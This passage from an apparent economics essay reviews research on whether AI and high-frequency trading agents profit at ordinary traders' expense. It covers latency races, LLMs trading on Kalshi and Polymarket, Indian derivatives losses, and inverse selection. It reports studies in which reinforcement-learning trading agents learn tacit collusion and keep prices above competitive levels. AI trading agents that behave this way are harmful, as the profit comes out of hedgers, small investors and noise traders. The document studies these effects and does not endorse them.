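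Order size also matters. A private investor who buys 100 shares pays the spread once, but a pension fund that wants a million shares has to split its order into pieces and trade for hours or days, which gives faster traders time to notice. *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (Korajczyk and Murphy, 2019) examines a regulatory change in Canada that led high-frequency traders to cut back. Spreads widened, but the price impact of institutions' trades fell, especially for well-informed institutions. The paper concludes that high-frequency trading is associated with lower costs for small, uninformed trades and higher costs for large, informed ones.

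Van Kervel and Menkveld's *High-Frequency Trading Around Large Institutional Orders* (2019) helps explain this result. High-frequency traders at first took the other side of large orders, which helps the institution placing them. But when an order was among the best informed, they eventually switched to trading in the same direction and competed with the institution for the remaining shares. The institution's costs are higher in these cases because traders detect what it is doing, which is a different problem from latency arbitrage. A well-informed investor can therefore lose to a counterparty that knows less about the company but has detected the investor's orders.

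However, small investors can do worse even when a market improves by the usual measures. In 2020 the Taiwan Stock Exchange switched from matching orders in frequent batches to trading continuously. A 2026 study by Lee and colleagues, which Aldridge describes, found that trading in small and medium-sized companies became easier and their prices more accurate, but faster traders captured more of the gains and individual investors in the smaller companies lost more.

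### How far speed stands in for better judgment

Most of this evidence concerns simple programs. Taking these opportunities is so mechanical that the main difficulty is getting there first, and firms have moved some of their trading algorithms from software to hardware to save time. The average race in London lasted 79 microseconds. An AI agent that took one second to read a headline would be more than 10,000 times too slow to take part. Most of the losers were also automated. Much of the volume in races came from trades in which the fastest firms beat each other or other trading firms' systems, and human investors bore the cost indirectly, through the spread.

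The model's logic also applies to delays much longer than microseconds. Suppose a company publishes a long filing while a private investor has a limit order waiting. If an AI agent understands the filing in ten seconds and the investor needs an hour, the agent has almost an hour in which it can trade against the investor's outdated price.

The sums could be larger, because news that takes skill to interpret may move a price further than a small change in a related futures contract does. If each jump were 40 cents instead of 4, with the same ten investors per jump, the half-spread would rise from 0.36 cents to 3.6 cents. Jumps that large would presumably be less frequent, which would offset some of the increase. The London figures therefore can't be scaled up to estimate what better AI judgment would cost people.

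An advantage in judgment may last longer than an advantage in speed. After a race, the new price is visible within moments and slower traders can catch up. If an AI agent is better than people at valuing companies, they may not accept that its price is right until the next earnings report, and it can keep trading with them until then. The agent is then closer to Kyle's patient informed trader than to a sniper. These losses are also harder to measure, because there is no failed cancellation to show that the losing side had realized its mistake.

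An agent that alone can interpret a filing correctly effectively has private information. If ten agents can interpret it equally well, they know the same thing at nearly the same time, and on an exchange that processes orders one by one, they would race to fill the investor's limit order. Each agent would make less, but the investor would sell at the same out-of-date price.

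## What trading agents that learn have been shown to do

The programs that compete on speed on exchanges mostly follow rules that people wrote, but other trading agents develop their own rules by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, records what each one earned and gradually favors the most profitable. Researchers have put such agents into simulated markets to see whether an agent with better information learns to profit from it, and whether competition among agents returns that profit to the other traders. Language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, can trade without such practice, and in early 2026 six of them did so with real money.

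### A market maker that knows about a large order

An investor who splits a large purchase into small pieces pushes the price up while still buying. *When AI Trading Agents Compete* (Jafree, Jain and Firoozye, 2025) tested whether a learning market maker would find a way to profit from this. In the simulated exchange, each order makes further orders more likely for a while, so sustained buying raises the price, much as in real markets. A slower trader must buy or sell at a steady pace of about one share a second, nearly 5% of the market's volume, while the market maker can act several times a second.

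The researchers trained the market maker alongside the slower trader and told it when the large order was under way and whether it was a purchase or a sale. They then ran 20 tests with purchases and 20 with sales. During purchases, the market maker's Sharpe ratio, which divides profit by how much it fluctuates, rose from about 40 to 150. During sales, it fell from 38 to −5, because the market maker tended to hold shares even when told that selling was pushing the price down. Further training didn't help, and left the market maker holding about the same number of shares whether the other trader was buying or selling.

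The slower trader got better prices with the learning market maker present, even when the market maker profited. The standard measure is slippage, the gap between the price when a large order starts and the average price the trader gets. With the learning market maker, slippage fell from 7.05 basis points to 0.24 for purchases and from 10.36 to 2.31 for sales. A likely reason is that the researchers let the market maker only post and cancel orders at the best prices. It could not use market orders to buy up shares ahead of the slower trader, and the orders it posted gave that trader more to trade against.

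The agent profited from its advantage in half of the tests, but not at the expense of the trader it knew about. The knowledge may still have done harm. A fair test would compare two equally skilled market makers, only one of which knew about the order, but the researchers could not do this because they had trained their uninformed version in a much thinner market. They also gave the agent information that a real one would have to work out for itself. A statistical formula generated all the other orders, so the simulated traders could never become wary and leave.

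### Learning not to compete

Kyle's formulas for several informed traders assume that those traders compete. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji replaced the informed traders in a similar market with two learning agents. In each round, both agents know the value of a new asset and choose how much to buy or sell without seeing each other's orders. Uninformed traders place random orders, and another group of investors ignores news about the asset and buys more when the price is low. A market maker sets the price.

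The agents use Q-learning, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. Each agent keeps a table with a score for every order size in every situation. A situation is defined by the asset's current value and the previous round's price and value. An agent usually places the order with the highest score but sometimes tries one at random, and it then adjusts that order's score based on the profit. The two agents can't communicate, and nobody programs them to cooperate.

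The two agents would earn more in total if both placed smaller orders, because smaller orders move the price less. But each could then gain at the other's expense by trading more, which in theory keeps them competing. In the simulations, the agents earned more than the competitive profit, and they did so in two ways.

In markets with few random orders and many investors who ignored news, the two agents learned to react to the previous price. As long as the price stayed moderate, both placed small orders. After an unusually large price movement, both traded heavily for a round or two, which reduced their profits, and then returned to small orders. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. When the researchers forced one agent to trade more for a single round, it gained in that round and both agents lost in the next. When the researchers removed the previous price from the agents' tables,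 the extra profit disappeared.

A price-trigger strategy fails if random orders move the price so much that an agent can't tell from it what the other did. It also fails if few investors ignore news, because informed traders must then trade so cautiously to hide what they know that random orders dominate the price. In both kinds of market, the agents still placed small orders, but because of a flaw in how they learned. A large purchase loses money if random buying happens to drive up the price at the same time. The agent then gives large purchases a low score and rarely tries them again, so the score stays too low. Good luck has no such lasting effect, because the agent repeats the order and its score soon drops to a realistic level. Both agents therefore abandoned large orders that would have made money on average. When the researchers forced one agent to trade more, the other didn't react.

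Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism collusion through "artificial intelligence" and the second collusion through "artificial stupidity." More random trading weakens the first and strengthens the second. The money comes mainly from the investors who ignore news under the first mechanism, and mainly from the traders who place random orders under the second. The researchers interpret the investors who ignore news as including pension funds and insurers hedging short-term risks.

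Both make the market less liquid and its prices less accurate. In Kyle's original model, too, other people's trades become more expensive when informed traders trade less. In the earlier numerical example, two agents that acted as one would make 6% more than two competitors. The price impact of an uninformed order would also be 6% higher, because when informed traders place smaller orders, each share of net buying is a sign of a larger mispricing.

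The extra profit in the simulations was modest. With few random orders, the two agents made about 10% more than they would have by competing. But they had little more to gain. In that market each share moves the price by a nearly fixed amount, and N competing agents then make a fraction

4N / (N + 1)²

of what a perfect cartel would make. For two agents this is 89%, so even a perfect cartel would earn only 12.5% more than two competitors. For ten agents it is 33%, so a cartel of ten would triple their combined profit. Collusion would cost other traders most in the markets where competition would otherwise have protected them best, although Dou and colleagues' theory also predicts that it gets harder to sustain as the number of agents grows.

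Learning took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. At one round per second of US stock market hours, that would take from about three years to more than 8,000 years. Firms can train agents much faster in simulations, but those agents learn to cooperate with simulated rivals, and real ones may behave differently. The two agents also used identical algorithms. A better learner would avoid the second mechanism, since an agent that gives less weight to its latest result can learn that large orders are profitable. However, when the researchers let the agents choose how advanced their learning would be, the agents sometimes settled on a less advanced version, even though either could have earned more by upgrading alone.

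In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because the researchers themselves say that there is no agreement, communication or intent. The distinction matters for legal liability but not for the incidence premise, because the other traders lose the same amount whatever the behavior is called.

### Market makers that learn

Learning agents can also set prices. Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, put two Q-learning market makers into a version of Glosten and Milgrom's market. A share is worth 0 or 4 with equal probability. Each client values it at its true worth plus or minus a random personal amount, and buys from the cheaper market maker if the price is below that valuation. Clients are more likely to buy when the share is worth 4, so the market makers face adverse selection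 and would break even at a price of 2.68.

After a million clients, the average price across 1,000 repetitions was 4.97. Since a share is worth 2 on average, the half-spread was 2.97 instead of 0.68. About 0.90 of the 2.97 covers the cost of selling to clients who know more, and the other 2.07 is profit.

These market makers could not use a price-trigger strategy, because their tables didn't include past prices. They failed to learn that undercutting pays. If both charge 5.00, each has an expected profit of 0.30 per client. If one cut its price to 4.90, it would win every sale and raise its expected profit to 0.59. But about 70% of clients would buy nothing, 21% would buy a share worth 4, for a profit of 0.90, and 8% would buy a worthless share, for a profit of 4.90. Because profits vary so much between clients, a program has to try the lower price many times to learn that it is more profitable.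 The programs experimented less and less over time and stopped cutting prices too soon.

Adverse selection made the market makers more competitive. Colliard and colleagues also ran the experiment with clients whose decisions did not depend on the share's true value. The market makers then charged less but made more profit on each sale. The researchers attribute this to profits being noisier without adverse selection, which makes undercutting harder to learn. In the example, a sale of a worthless share for 4.90 is nearly twice as likely without adverse selection, and the standard deviation of profit per client rises from about 1.3 to 1.7. Clients as a group still paid higher prices with adverse selection, because the smaller profit margin didn't make up for the cost of selling to people who knew more.

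When the researchers made the share's value more volatile after training, which increases adverse selection, the market makers soon raised their prices to clients, but they didn't lower them when the value was made less volatile. If real market makers learned this way, a temporary influx of better-informed AI agents could leave everyone else paying more even after those agents had gone.

In Glosten and Milgrom's theory, two competing market makers are enough to bring the price down to the break-even level. Two market makers that used Q-learning kept prices above that level, but adding more brought prices closer to it. HEC Paris' *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive* (2026) estimates that the programs might need billions of trades to become properly competitive, and notes that markets change too quickly for that. The firms that own the programs also have little reason to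 make them experiment more. A program that learns to undercut its rival gains business only until the rival learns to cut its price too, which leaves both firms worse off.

In both sets of simulations, competition between two learning agents returned less of the profit to other traders than standard theory predicts, which supports the premise about incidence. How far this applies to more capable agents is uncertain, because a Q-learning program learns to undercut only by trial and error, while a language model has been trained on text about price competition and could undercut a rival on its first day.

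### Language models trading with real money

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, a large prediction market, from January 12 to March 9, 2026. The models could search the web, keep notes and trade every 15 to 45 minutes, and no person approved or overruled their trades. From February 9, the models also traded with real money on Polymarket, another large prediction market.

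| Model | Kalshi return | Kalshi trades | Polymarket return | Polymarket trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 361 | −0.1% | 95 |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | −20.0% | 424 | −1.9% | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 452 | −0.4% | 127 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 886 | −2.7% | 86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 664 | −1.8% | 155 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 129 | 0.0% | 0 |

None of the six models made money on either market. On Kalshi, the researchers picked the 29 series of contracts the models could trade, but on Polymarket the models searched for their own. Choosing where to trade may have helped them on Polymarket, which would fit the premise about selection. But they also traded for half as long there and made far fewer trades, and Zhang and colleagues can't rule out that Polymarket's prices were more favorable.

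Trading costs account for some of the losses. The models mostly bought at whatever price was on offer, and the spread in such markets is often 2 to 5 cents. Someone who buys a contract at 50 cents when the best bid is 48 would lose 4% by selling it immediately. The experiment also had no human comparison group. It shows that these models could not beat prices set by all the other traders, human and automated, but a typical person given $10,000 and the same rules might have done no better.

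*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an earlier test called Prophet Arena, leading models forecast about as accurately as the market but did not break even. This makes sense, because a trader who only matches the market's accuracy has no edge to pay for the spread.

In their own experiment, Wang and colleagues used an AI agent's past forecasts on Polymarket to compare rules for betting on them. Betting $10 on each of 58 contracts that the agent considered underpriced lost 10.7%. Betting more where the agent disagreed more with the market lost 55.5%. The agent brings this kind of adverse selection on itself. When a trader's estimates are worse than the market's, the contracts that look like the best bargains tend to be the ones it has misjudged most, and better-informed traders are happy to sell them.

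The researchers then added fixed rules that rejected doubtful trades and limited the size of each bet, and trading on the same forecasts returned 15.9%, or $131 on $820 of bets. That result rests on 42 trades, and the forecasts had an average squared error of 0.258, which is worse than the 0.25 from giving every event a 50% chance. The profit is therefore weak evidence that the agent knew more than the people it traded with.

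Newer models have had shorter trials. Zhang and colleagues ran four of them for three days in March, with simulated money at real prices. On Kalshi, GPT-5.4 gained 1.2% on five trades. On Polymarket, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.1%. The researchers warn that chance alone could move returns by 5% in either direction over three days, and that simulated orders always go through, whereas real orders often go unfilled. Developers have since released considerably stronger models, so these results are weak evidence of what the best agents could earn at the end of 2026.

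### Working out what other traders know

Prices on Kalshi reflect news, luck and the skill of thousands of other traders, so it is hard to tell why a model lost. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* uses a controlled experiment to isolate one skill, inferring what other traders know from their trades. Three AI agents each receive part of the information about a yes-or-no question, and together they have enough to answer it with certainty. They then take turns trading a contract on the answer. If each agent can infer what the others know, the price should move to the correct answer.

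The experiment included 1,772 such markets, run in January 2026, mostly with smaller models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini. In the two easier versions, the typical market ended with the probability of the right answer close to 100%. In the third version it was 73%, and in the hardest it was only 50%, no better than chance. The hardest version requires more than two steps of reasoning about what others know about what others know, and most people in comparable experiments also manage no more than two.

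In April a further 576 markets used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models found the right answer more often than the earlier ones in the three easier versions. In the hardest version they failed about as often, but their prices stayed near 50%, whereas the earlier models had often been confidently wrong. That is an improvement for a trader, because others can profit by trading against a confidently wrong price.

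Models that scored higher on general tests of ability made more money, which supports the premise that more capable traders have an advantage, at least among AI agents. Any given model made less when the others in its market were more capable, which suggests that the advantage shrinks as rivals catch up. But all the traders were AI agents, so we can't tell from this experiment whether people would get any of what the agents lose.

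The agents in the January experiment planned poorly. Kyle's informed trader profits most from private information by spreading trades over many rounds. These agents could post messages to one another and tended to hide what they knew, which is sensible while trades remain. But they became more open in rounds 3 and 6, as if trading were about to end, even in markets that lasted nine rounds. Telling them to think ahead made no difference. An agent with this weakness would reveal its information too early, which would benefit the people trading with it.

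### Professionals and private investors with AI

Professional investors who use AI may have a larger edge than a language model left to trade alone. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* cites a 2026 study by Sheng and colleagues in which hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 2–4% a year more than funds that didn't, after adjusting for risk. Funds that adopt new technology early may also be better run, so AI may not account for the whole difference. But if AI accounts for much of it, the stronger party in today's markets is a firm that combines AI with its own data and experienced staff.

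Private investors can use AI agents too, on platforms such as Robinhood. Access to a good model alone doesn't give them an advantage, because other traders can use the same model and may give it better data. An agent can also trade much more often than its owner would. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 16 trades a day on Kalshi. If an agent traded the full value of an account once every trading day, at a half-spread of 0.05%, it would cost its owner about 12% of the account a year.

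## How much ordinary traders lose where algorithms dominate

Most people who trade Indian stock options lose money, as do most people who bet on prediction markets. In both markets, much of the money goes to firms or accounts that trade automatically. The size of these losses is fairly well known, but it is harder to work out how much of them comes from adverse selection, and how much of that is due to AI.

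### Losses in Indian derivatives

India has one of the world's largest markets in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Small traders there mostly trade options, which give the buyer the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price on or before a set date. An option near that date costs little and can multiply in value or become worthless within hours. In the year to March 2026, 59% of turnover in Indian index options was on the contracts' last day.

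Patankar and Rath (2026), two officials at India's market regulator, SEBI, wrote *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)*. It uses records from 15 large brokers that serve about 90% of individual traders. In the year to March 2026, 87.7% of these traders lost money. Their combined net loss was 917 billion rupees, or about 117,000 rupees each. Of the traders whose income is known, about three-quarters declared less than 500,000 rupees a year.

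An investor who owns shares may lose money on options bought as insurance against a fall in their value. But 35% of the people who traded derivatives in the two years to March 2026 owned no shares or share funds at the end of that period.

Another set of figures covers every trader in the market but leaves out brokers' fees, taxes and other costs. By this measure, individuals lost 722 billion rupees in the year to March 2026. Proprietary firms, which trade with their own money, gained about 445 billion, and foreign investors gained about 139 billion. These figures cannot be added to or subtracted from the 917 billion, because the two cover different groups of traders and only the 917 billion includes costs.

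### What counts as an algorithmic trader

According to Patankar and Rath, "algo entities" made 99% of the profits of proprietary firms and foreign investors. But an entity gets this label if it places just one algorithmic order in a year, so the 99% would include the profits of a firm that placed one such order but made all its profitable trades by hand.

The table gives gains and losses before costs for the two years to March 2026, in billions of rupees.

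| Group | At least one algorithmic order | No algorithmic orders |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary firms | +895 | +10 |
| Foreign investors | +447 | +3 |
| Companies and trusts | +108 | +34 |
| Mutual funds | +82 | 0 |
| Individuals | −517 | −1,184 |

Individuals labeled as algorithmic traders accounted for 30% of all individual losses, although only about 15% of individual traders had the label in the second year. Using an algorithm evidently doesn't make small traders profitable. But the label is even less reliable for individuals than for firms, because brokers automatically close some customers' positions near the end of the day, and the exchanges may record these as algorithmic orders. People who trade a lot are also more likely to have at least one order recorded as algorithmic, and they can lose more.

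Proprietary firms do about 60% of all trading and are the main suppliers of prices to everyone else. Part of their profit is payment for that service, so the profits don't prove that these firms have better information. The ten firms with the highest turnover made about three-quarters of the group's profit, which suggests that scale and technology matter but doesn't show what those firms knew.

The share of people who lose also did not rise as algorithmic trading spread. It stayed between 90% and 92% in each of the four years to March 2025, then fell to 87.7% after SEBI tightened its rules and a fifth of traders left. Loss rates were similar elsewhere before today's AI. Patankar and Rath cite a 2020 study of Brazil in which 97% of people who day-traded share-index futures for more than 300 days lost money, and a 2009 study of South Korea in which about 75% of day traders did.

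### Who wins on prediction markets

Polymarket publishes every trade by account. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) uses this record to study 588 million trades worth $67 billion. The top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of all profits. Successful traders tended to post limit orders at prices that turned out to be favorable, while unsuccessful ones tended to use market orders. The researchers closely examined the most successful accounts and concluded that insider trading probably doesn't explain their profits.

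*Beyond Profit Rankings* (Jia and Sun, 2027) gives newer figures for 1.54 million wallets up to mid-October 2026. About 69% of the wallets had lost money, and the top 1% of all wallets had made 89% of the profits.

Profits could be this concentrated without much skill, since a few accounts bet far more than the rest and some of them will be lucky. The premise about advantage requires a lasting edge, which should show up as repeated success. Akey and colleagues found that monthly results were modestly persistent, but thought that this might reflect which traders remained in the sample. Jia and Sun followed 1,101 wallets with good records. Those that made money one week had 2.6 times the odds of making money the next, but past results predicted much less once the researchers excluded wallets that had neither gained nor lost the week before. The researchers also used real money to copy trades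 by wallets with good records, making 20 purchases of about a dollar each. They paid more than the original trader in 13 of them and lost about $3 in total. The test was tiny, but it illustrates how a follower can bet on the same outcome as a successful trader and do worse.

Kalshi doesn't publish accounts' trading histories, but *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) uses anonymized records that the company provided from its 2024 election markets. People who traded only once had the lowest returns of any group. Those with more than 5,000 trades had the highest returns and accounted for 79% of the money traded. The one-time traders had put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, who lost. If she had won, many of them would have made money, so a single election can't establish that the frequent traders knew more.

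### Accounts that look automated

The best evidence on automated traders uses a rule devised by Joshua Della Vedova, a finance professor at the University of San Diego. The rule classifies a Polymarket wallet as a bot if it averages at least 50 trades per active day or makes at least 1,000 trades in total. In *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, Silverman, Popper and Patino applied the rule to all wallets active between the start of 2025 and April 2026. The bots as a group gained $131 million, and everyone else lost the same amount. Most of the gain went to 823 accounts that each made more than $100,000, while a majority of the bots lost money.

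Della Vedova found that ordinary traders picked the right outcome more often than bots did, but bought late and at bad prices. For example, a trader who pays 90 cents for contracts on events that happen 85% of the time would usually be right but lose an average of 5 cents per contract. A bot that bought the same contracts at 70 cents, before the news was widely known, would gain an average of 15 cents. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, a summary of Della Vedova's research, reports that accuracy and profit were almost unrelated, and that the bots behaved more like market makers than like people betting on an opinion.

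The rule can misclassify accounts. A dedicated human can make 50 trades in a day, and a slow AI agent may make only two. A trader who loses everything after 300 trades never reaches 1,000, so the bot group tends to exclude failures. Some busy accounts may not be trading for profit. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Volume Inflated by ‘Artificial’ Activity, Study Finds* (2025) describes Columbia University research that attributed an average of 25% of Polymarket's trading over three years to people rapidly buying and selling the same contracts to create artificial volume.

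Automated traders can make some profits without forecasting the outcome. If a contract that pays $1 on YES costs 52 cents and the matching NO contract costs 45 cents, anyone who buys both gains 3 cents whatever happens. According to a 2025 study reported by DL News, traders made almost $40 million from such arbitrage on Polymarket in one year. The three most successful wallets made $4.2 million from about 10,200 bets.

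Programs can also profit from other people's inside information. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) found signs of insider trading in some political markets, especially those about military activity. Polymarket's records are public, so a fast trader can spot a suspected insider's bets and copy them.

### How accepting a bad price differs from adverse selection

In Glosten and Milgrom's model, the market maker posts a price and loses when an informed customer accepts it. On prediction markets, most of the losers are instead traders who accept prices that somebody else has posted.

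Suppose a person pays 45 cents for a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, and events of that kind happen 37% of the time. The person loses 8 cents on average because the price is too high. The expected loss on each completed purchase would still be 8 cents if a coin toss decided whether the purchase went through, and the seller may have made the same offer to everyone.

Adverse selection can still affect people who accept quoted prices. A market maker that expects to face informed traders widens its spread, which raises costs for everyone who trades with it. A well-informed agent can also choose its deals in advance by offering only contracts it believes are overpriced, which is adverse selection in the strict sense.

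Data in *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) fit this possibility. In one day of trading in five-minute Bitcoin contracts on Polymarket, persistent market makers made 91.4% of their profit when contracts paid out and the rest from buying and selling beforehand. Their positions paid off 56.8% of the time. They may have forecast better than their customers, or their customers may have been reliably wrong.

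### A test of informed trading on Kalshi

*Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) tries to distinguish informed trading from customers' mistakes by comparing two kinds of market on Kalshi, using 41.6 million trades. "Single-name" markets concern one company or person, such as whether a chief executive will resign, so a few insiders may know the answer. "Broad-based" markets concern outcomes such as inflation or the level of a share index, which hardly anyone can know in advance.

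Orders moved prices more in the single-name markets, and the effect was almost entirely permanent, as one would expect if the orders contained information. Yet market makers did better there. They earned 1.91 cents per contract before fees, compared with 0.82 cents in broad-based markets. (These figures assume that market makers hold their contracts until they pay out, as most on Polymarket do.)

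The spread alone could not have protected them. Let m be the fraction of customers who are informed, s the market maker's income from the spread, g the amount by which other customers overpay, and L the loss on a sale to an informed customer. The market maker breaks even if

s + (1 − m)g = mL

At a price of 50 cents, L is 50 cents, because the informed buyer collects $1. The typical half-spread was about 3 cents. If nobody overpaid, the market maker could break even only if at most 6% of customers were informed. If uninformed customers overpaid by 8 cents, it could break even with up to about 19% informed.

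People overpaid, mainly for YES contracts. In single-name markets, contracts priced between 40 and 50 cents paid out 37% of the time, 8.6 percentage points less often than their prices implied. The average gap was 4.5 points across all single-name markets and 0.2 points in broad-based markets. The following table shows the gains and losses of people who accepted posted prices in single-name markets.

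| Contract bought | Event happened | Event did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| YES | +$8.31 million | −$18.22 million |
| NO | −$6.65 million | +$11.97 million |

Together these customers lost about $4.6 million to market makers. Those who were right gained $20.3 million, but the table can't show how much of that came from inside knowledge, good research or luck.

One market was on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. Members of a student fraternity learned that he would not and bought NO, and the price of YES fell from about 70 cents to 30. Market makers lost money to the fraternity members but still finished $29,274 ahead because other people kept buying YES.

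In another market, people bet on whether Netflix would use the phrase "Warner Bros" during an earnings call. When an executive said "Warner Brothers," the price of YES jumped. Traders who had read the rules knew that only the exact phrase counted, and they bought NO for the next 40 minutes while the price of YES fell from about 90 cents to below 40. Market makers lost $75,754 over the life of the market. Traders can therefore cause adverse selection without inside information, by reading public facts more carefully. An AI agent that compared a live transcript with the rules could have made the same trade within seconds.

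### Splitting the losses by cause

Trading costs are the easiest cause of losses to measure. Individuals who traded through the brokers in SEBI's sample paid about 250 billion rupees in costs in the year to March 2026, or 27% of their net loss. Brokers received 44% of this, and 27% went to the government's tax on trades. Costs raised the share of traders who lost money from 82.1% to 87.7%, so they turned some small winners into losers but do not explain why most people lose.

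Love of long shots explains some of the worst results. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, examined 46,282 Kalshi contracts up to April 2025 and found that people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money. For a contract that costs P dollars, Kalshi charged people who accepted a posted price a fee of

0.07 × P × (1 − P)

The fee on a 5-cent contract is a third of a cent, or less than 7% of the price. Most of the loss therefore comes from paying too much for unlikely events. Contracts that cost more than 50 cents earned a small profit on average.

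Bürgi and colleagues also report an average return of about −20%, but Kalshi's customers did not lose a fifth of all the money they staked. The average gives every contract equal weight, regardless of how much money people spent on it. Bartlett and O'Hara point out that a 5-cent contract that fails counts as −100%, while a 95-cent contract that succeeds counts as only +5.3%.

Overconfidence might explain why people also overpay for contracts priced near 50 cents, which aren't long shots. In a model by Bürgi and colleagues, traders disagree about how likely an event is, and those with the most extreme opinions accept a posted price because they don't want to risk missing the trade. Less certain traders get better prices by posting offers and waiting. Modest disagreement and a slight tendency to overestimate small probabilities are enough to reproduce the losses in the data, even though nobody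 in the model has better information than anyone else. Losses on market orders and gains on limit orders are therefore not evidence of adverse selection.

Poor execution, such as buying late or crossing a wide spread, is harder to separate from the advantages of faster traders. A person who buys at 90 cents after a bot has bought at 70 has bought late. But if the bot is also the seller at 90 cents and has correctly estimated the probability at 85%, the same purchase is adverse selection.

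Some losses may come from manipulated outcomes rather than from either side's skill. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) examines this in short-term cryptocurrency contracts on Polymarket. Daily trading in these contracts was $30–40 million by March 2026.

Bartlett and O'Hara's results allow a rough comparison for someone who buys YES at about 45 cents in a single-name market. The buyer loses about 8.6 cents to overpricing and pays a fee of about 1.7 cents. The additional informed trading in single-name markets directly costs the buyer an estimated 0.7 to 1.2 cents, which is how much wider half-spreads were there than in broad-based markets, measured using only fresh price quotes. By this comparison, the buyer loses several times as much to optimistic pricing as to adverse selection.

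However, adverse selection also helps keep the price too high. Traders who notice that YES is overpriced could sell it in all single-name markets, and competition among them should bring the price down. This strategy would have earned $9.9 million before fees, more than twice what market makers earned by quoting both sides. But its results varied more than three times as much from market to market, and the event always happened in the worst fifth of markets, where sellers were most at risk from informed buyers. That risk discourages people from correcting the price, so optimistic buyers keep overpaying.

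Ordinary buyers still overpay despite competition among market makers, whose profit in single-name markets has stayed between about 1 and 3 cents per contract while trading has grown enormously. More capable AI could make this better or worse for buyers. If it can identify which contracts are safe to sell, competition among AI sellers would lower prices for optimistic buyers. If it mostly finds cases like the Netflix call, market makers would face more informed customers and might widen their spreads or leave.

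Ordinary people who post limit orders are a textbook case of traders exposed to adverse selection, and they are more common than one might expect. Bartlett and O'Hara quote Kalshi as saying in 2025 that large institutions made only about 5% of matched offers and that the rest came from more than 2,000 smaller market makers, including some individuals.

### The data needed to measure AI's share

None of these studies can say what fraction of people's losses is due to AI. Suppose a person accepts a price P for a contract when the midpoint between the bid and the ask is M, pays a fee f and eventually receives V. The loss is

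(P − M) + f + (M − V)

The first term is the cost of the spread and the second is the fee. The third, averaged over many trades, shows how far the market price was from the contract's true value. Researchers could measure all three with existing data, but to find the part due to AI they would also need to know who was on the other side of each trade. If M − V were larger when an AI agent was the seller than when a person sold a similar contract at a similar price, the agent would be choosing its sales well.

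For people who post limit orders, the useful measure of loss is how far the price moves against them after someone fills the order. A move within milliseconds suggests that they lost to a faster trader, while one that takes hours or days suggests that the other trader had better judgment.

India is closest to having such data. Its exchanges record whether each order came from an algorithm, so SEBI could calculate profits order by order instead of labeling a whole firm for the year. SEBI would need a separate code for positions that brokers close automatically, and another to distinguish AI systems from programs that follow fixed rules. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that one person may use several Polymarket wallets and several people may share one. Kalshi does not release comparable user data (Pew Research Center, 2026), although the election study shows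 that it can provide anonymized records.

Even with complete records, it would be hard to tell whether AI agents cause people's losses, because the agents may trade more in the markets that attract the most optimistic people, who would lose money there anyway. An outage at a major AI provider could help answer this, because it would remove many agents at once for reasons unrelated to any contract. If people lost less per trade during the outage, that would be evidence that the agents had been causing losses. If spreads widened and people lost more, the agents had probably been saving them money.

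## When the AI side predicts people better than they predict it

In the trades described so far, the stronger party knew more about a share or a contract, but an AI agent may also know more about the person it is dealing with. Brunnermeier has developed two ideas about this. In inverse selection, a seller can infer a customer's risk or value better than the customer can. In asymmetric understanding, one party can predict how the other will respond, but the other can't predict it. A seller could explain an inverse selection advantage in a sentence, such as "people with your habits claim less than they expect," whereas under asymmetric understanding the weaker party could not follow the explanation.

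### An insurer that knows what a customer's habits mean

In Akerlof's example, older Americans knew more about their health than insurers did. *Inverse selection* (Brunnermeier, Lamba and Segura-Rodriguez, 2026) gives the insurer some of that advantage. In its model, each customer has two traits that affect medical costs. Customers know the first, such as whether their habits are healthy. Nobody can observe the second, a physical vulnerability, but the insurer has enough data to know how often it occurs with each kind of habit.

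Take a hypothetical market with one insurer. Half of the customers have healthy habits, and half of all customers have the vulnerability. Someone with healthy habits and no vulnerability can expect medical costs of $1,000 a year. Unhealthy habits add $400 and the vulnerability adds $1,200. Let s be the share of people with unhealthy habits who have the vulnerability, so that the share among people with healthy habits is 1 − s. Expected costs are then

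unhealthy habits: 1,400 + 1,200s

healthy habits: 2,200 − 1,200s

If s is one-half, people with unhealthy habits cost $2,000 and the others cost $1,600. If s is one-sixth, perhaps because people with a family history of illness take better care of themselves, people with unhealthy habits cost $1,600 and the others cost $2,000. If s is one-third, both groups cost $1,800. Customers know their own habits, but only the insurer knows s.

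People buy insurance because they dislike risk. Suppose a customer values full cover at $500 more than its expected payout, and that a policy covering a fraction x of the customer's losses leaves a risk that feels like losing 500(1 − x)² dollars.

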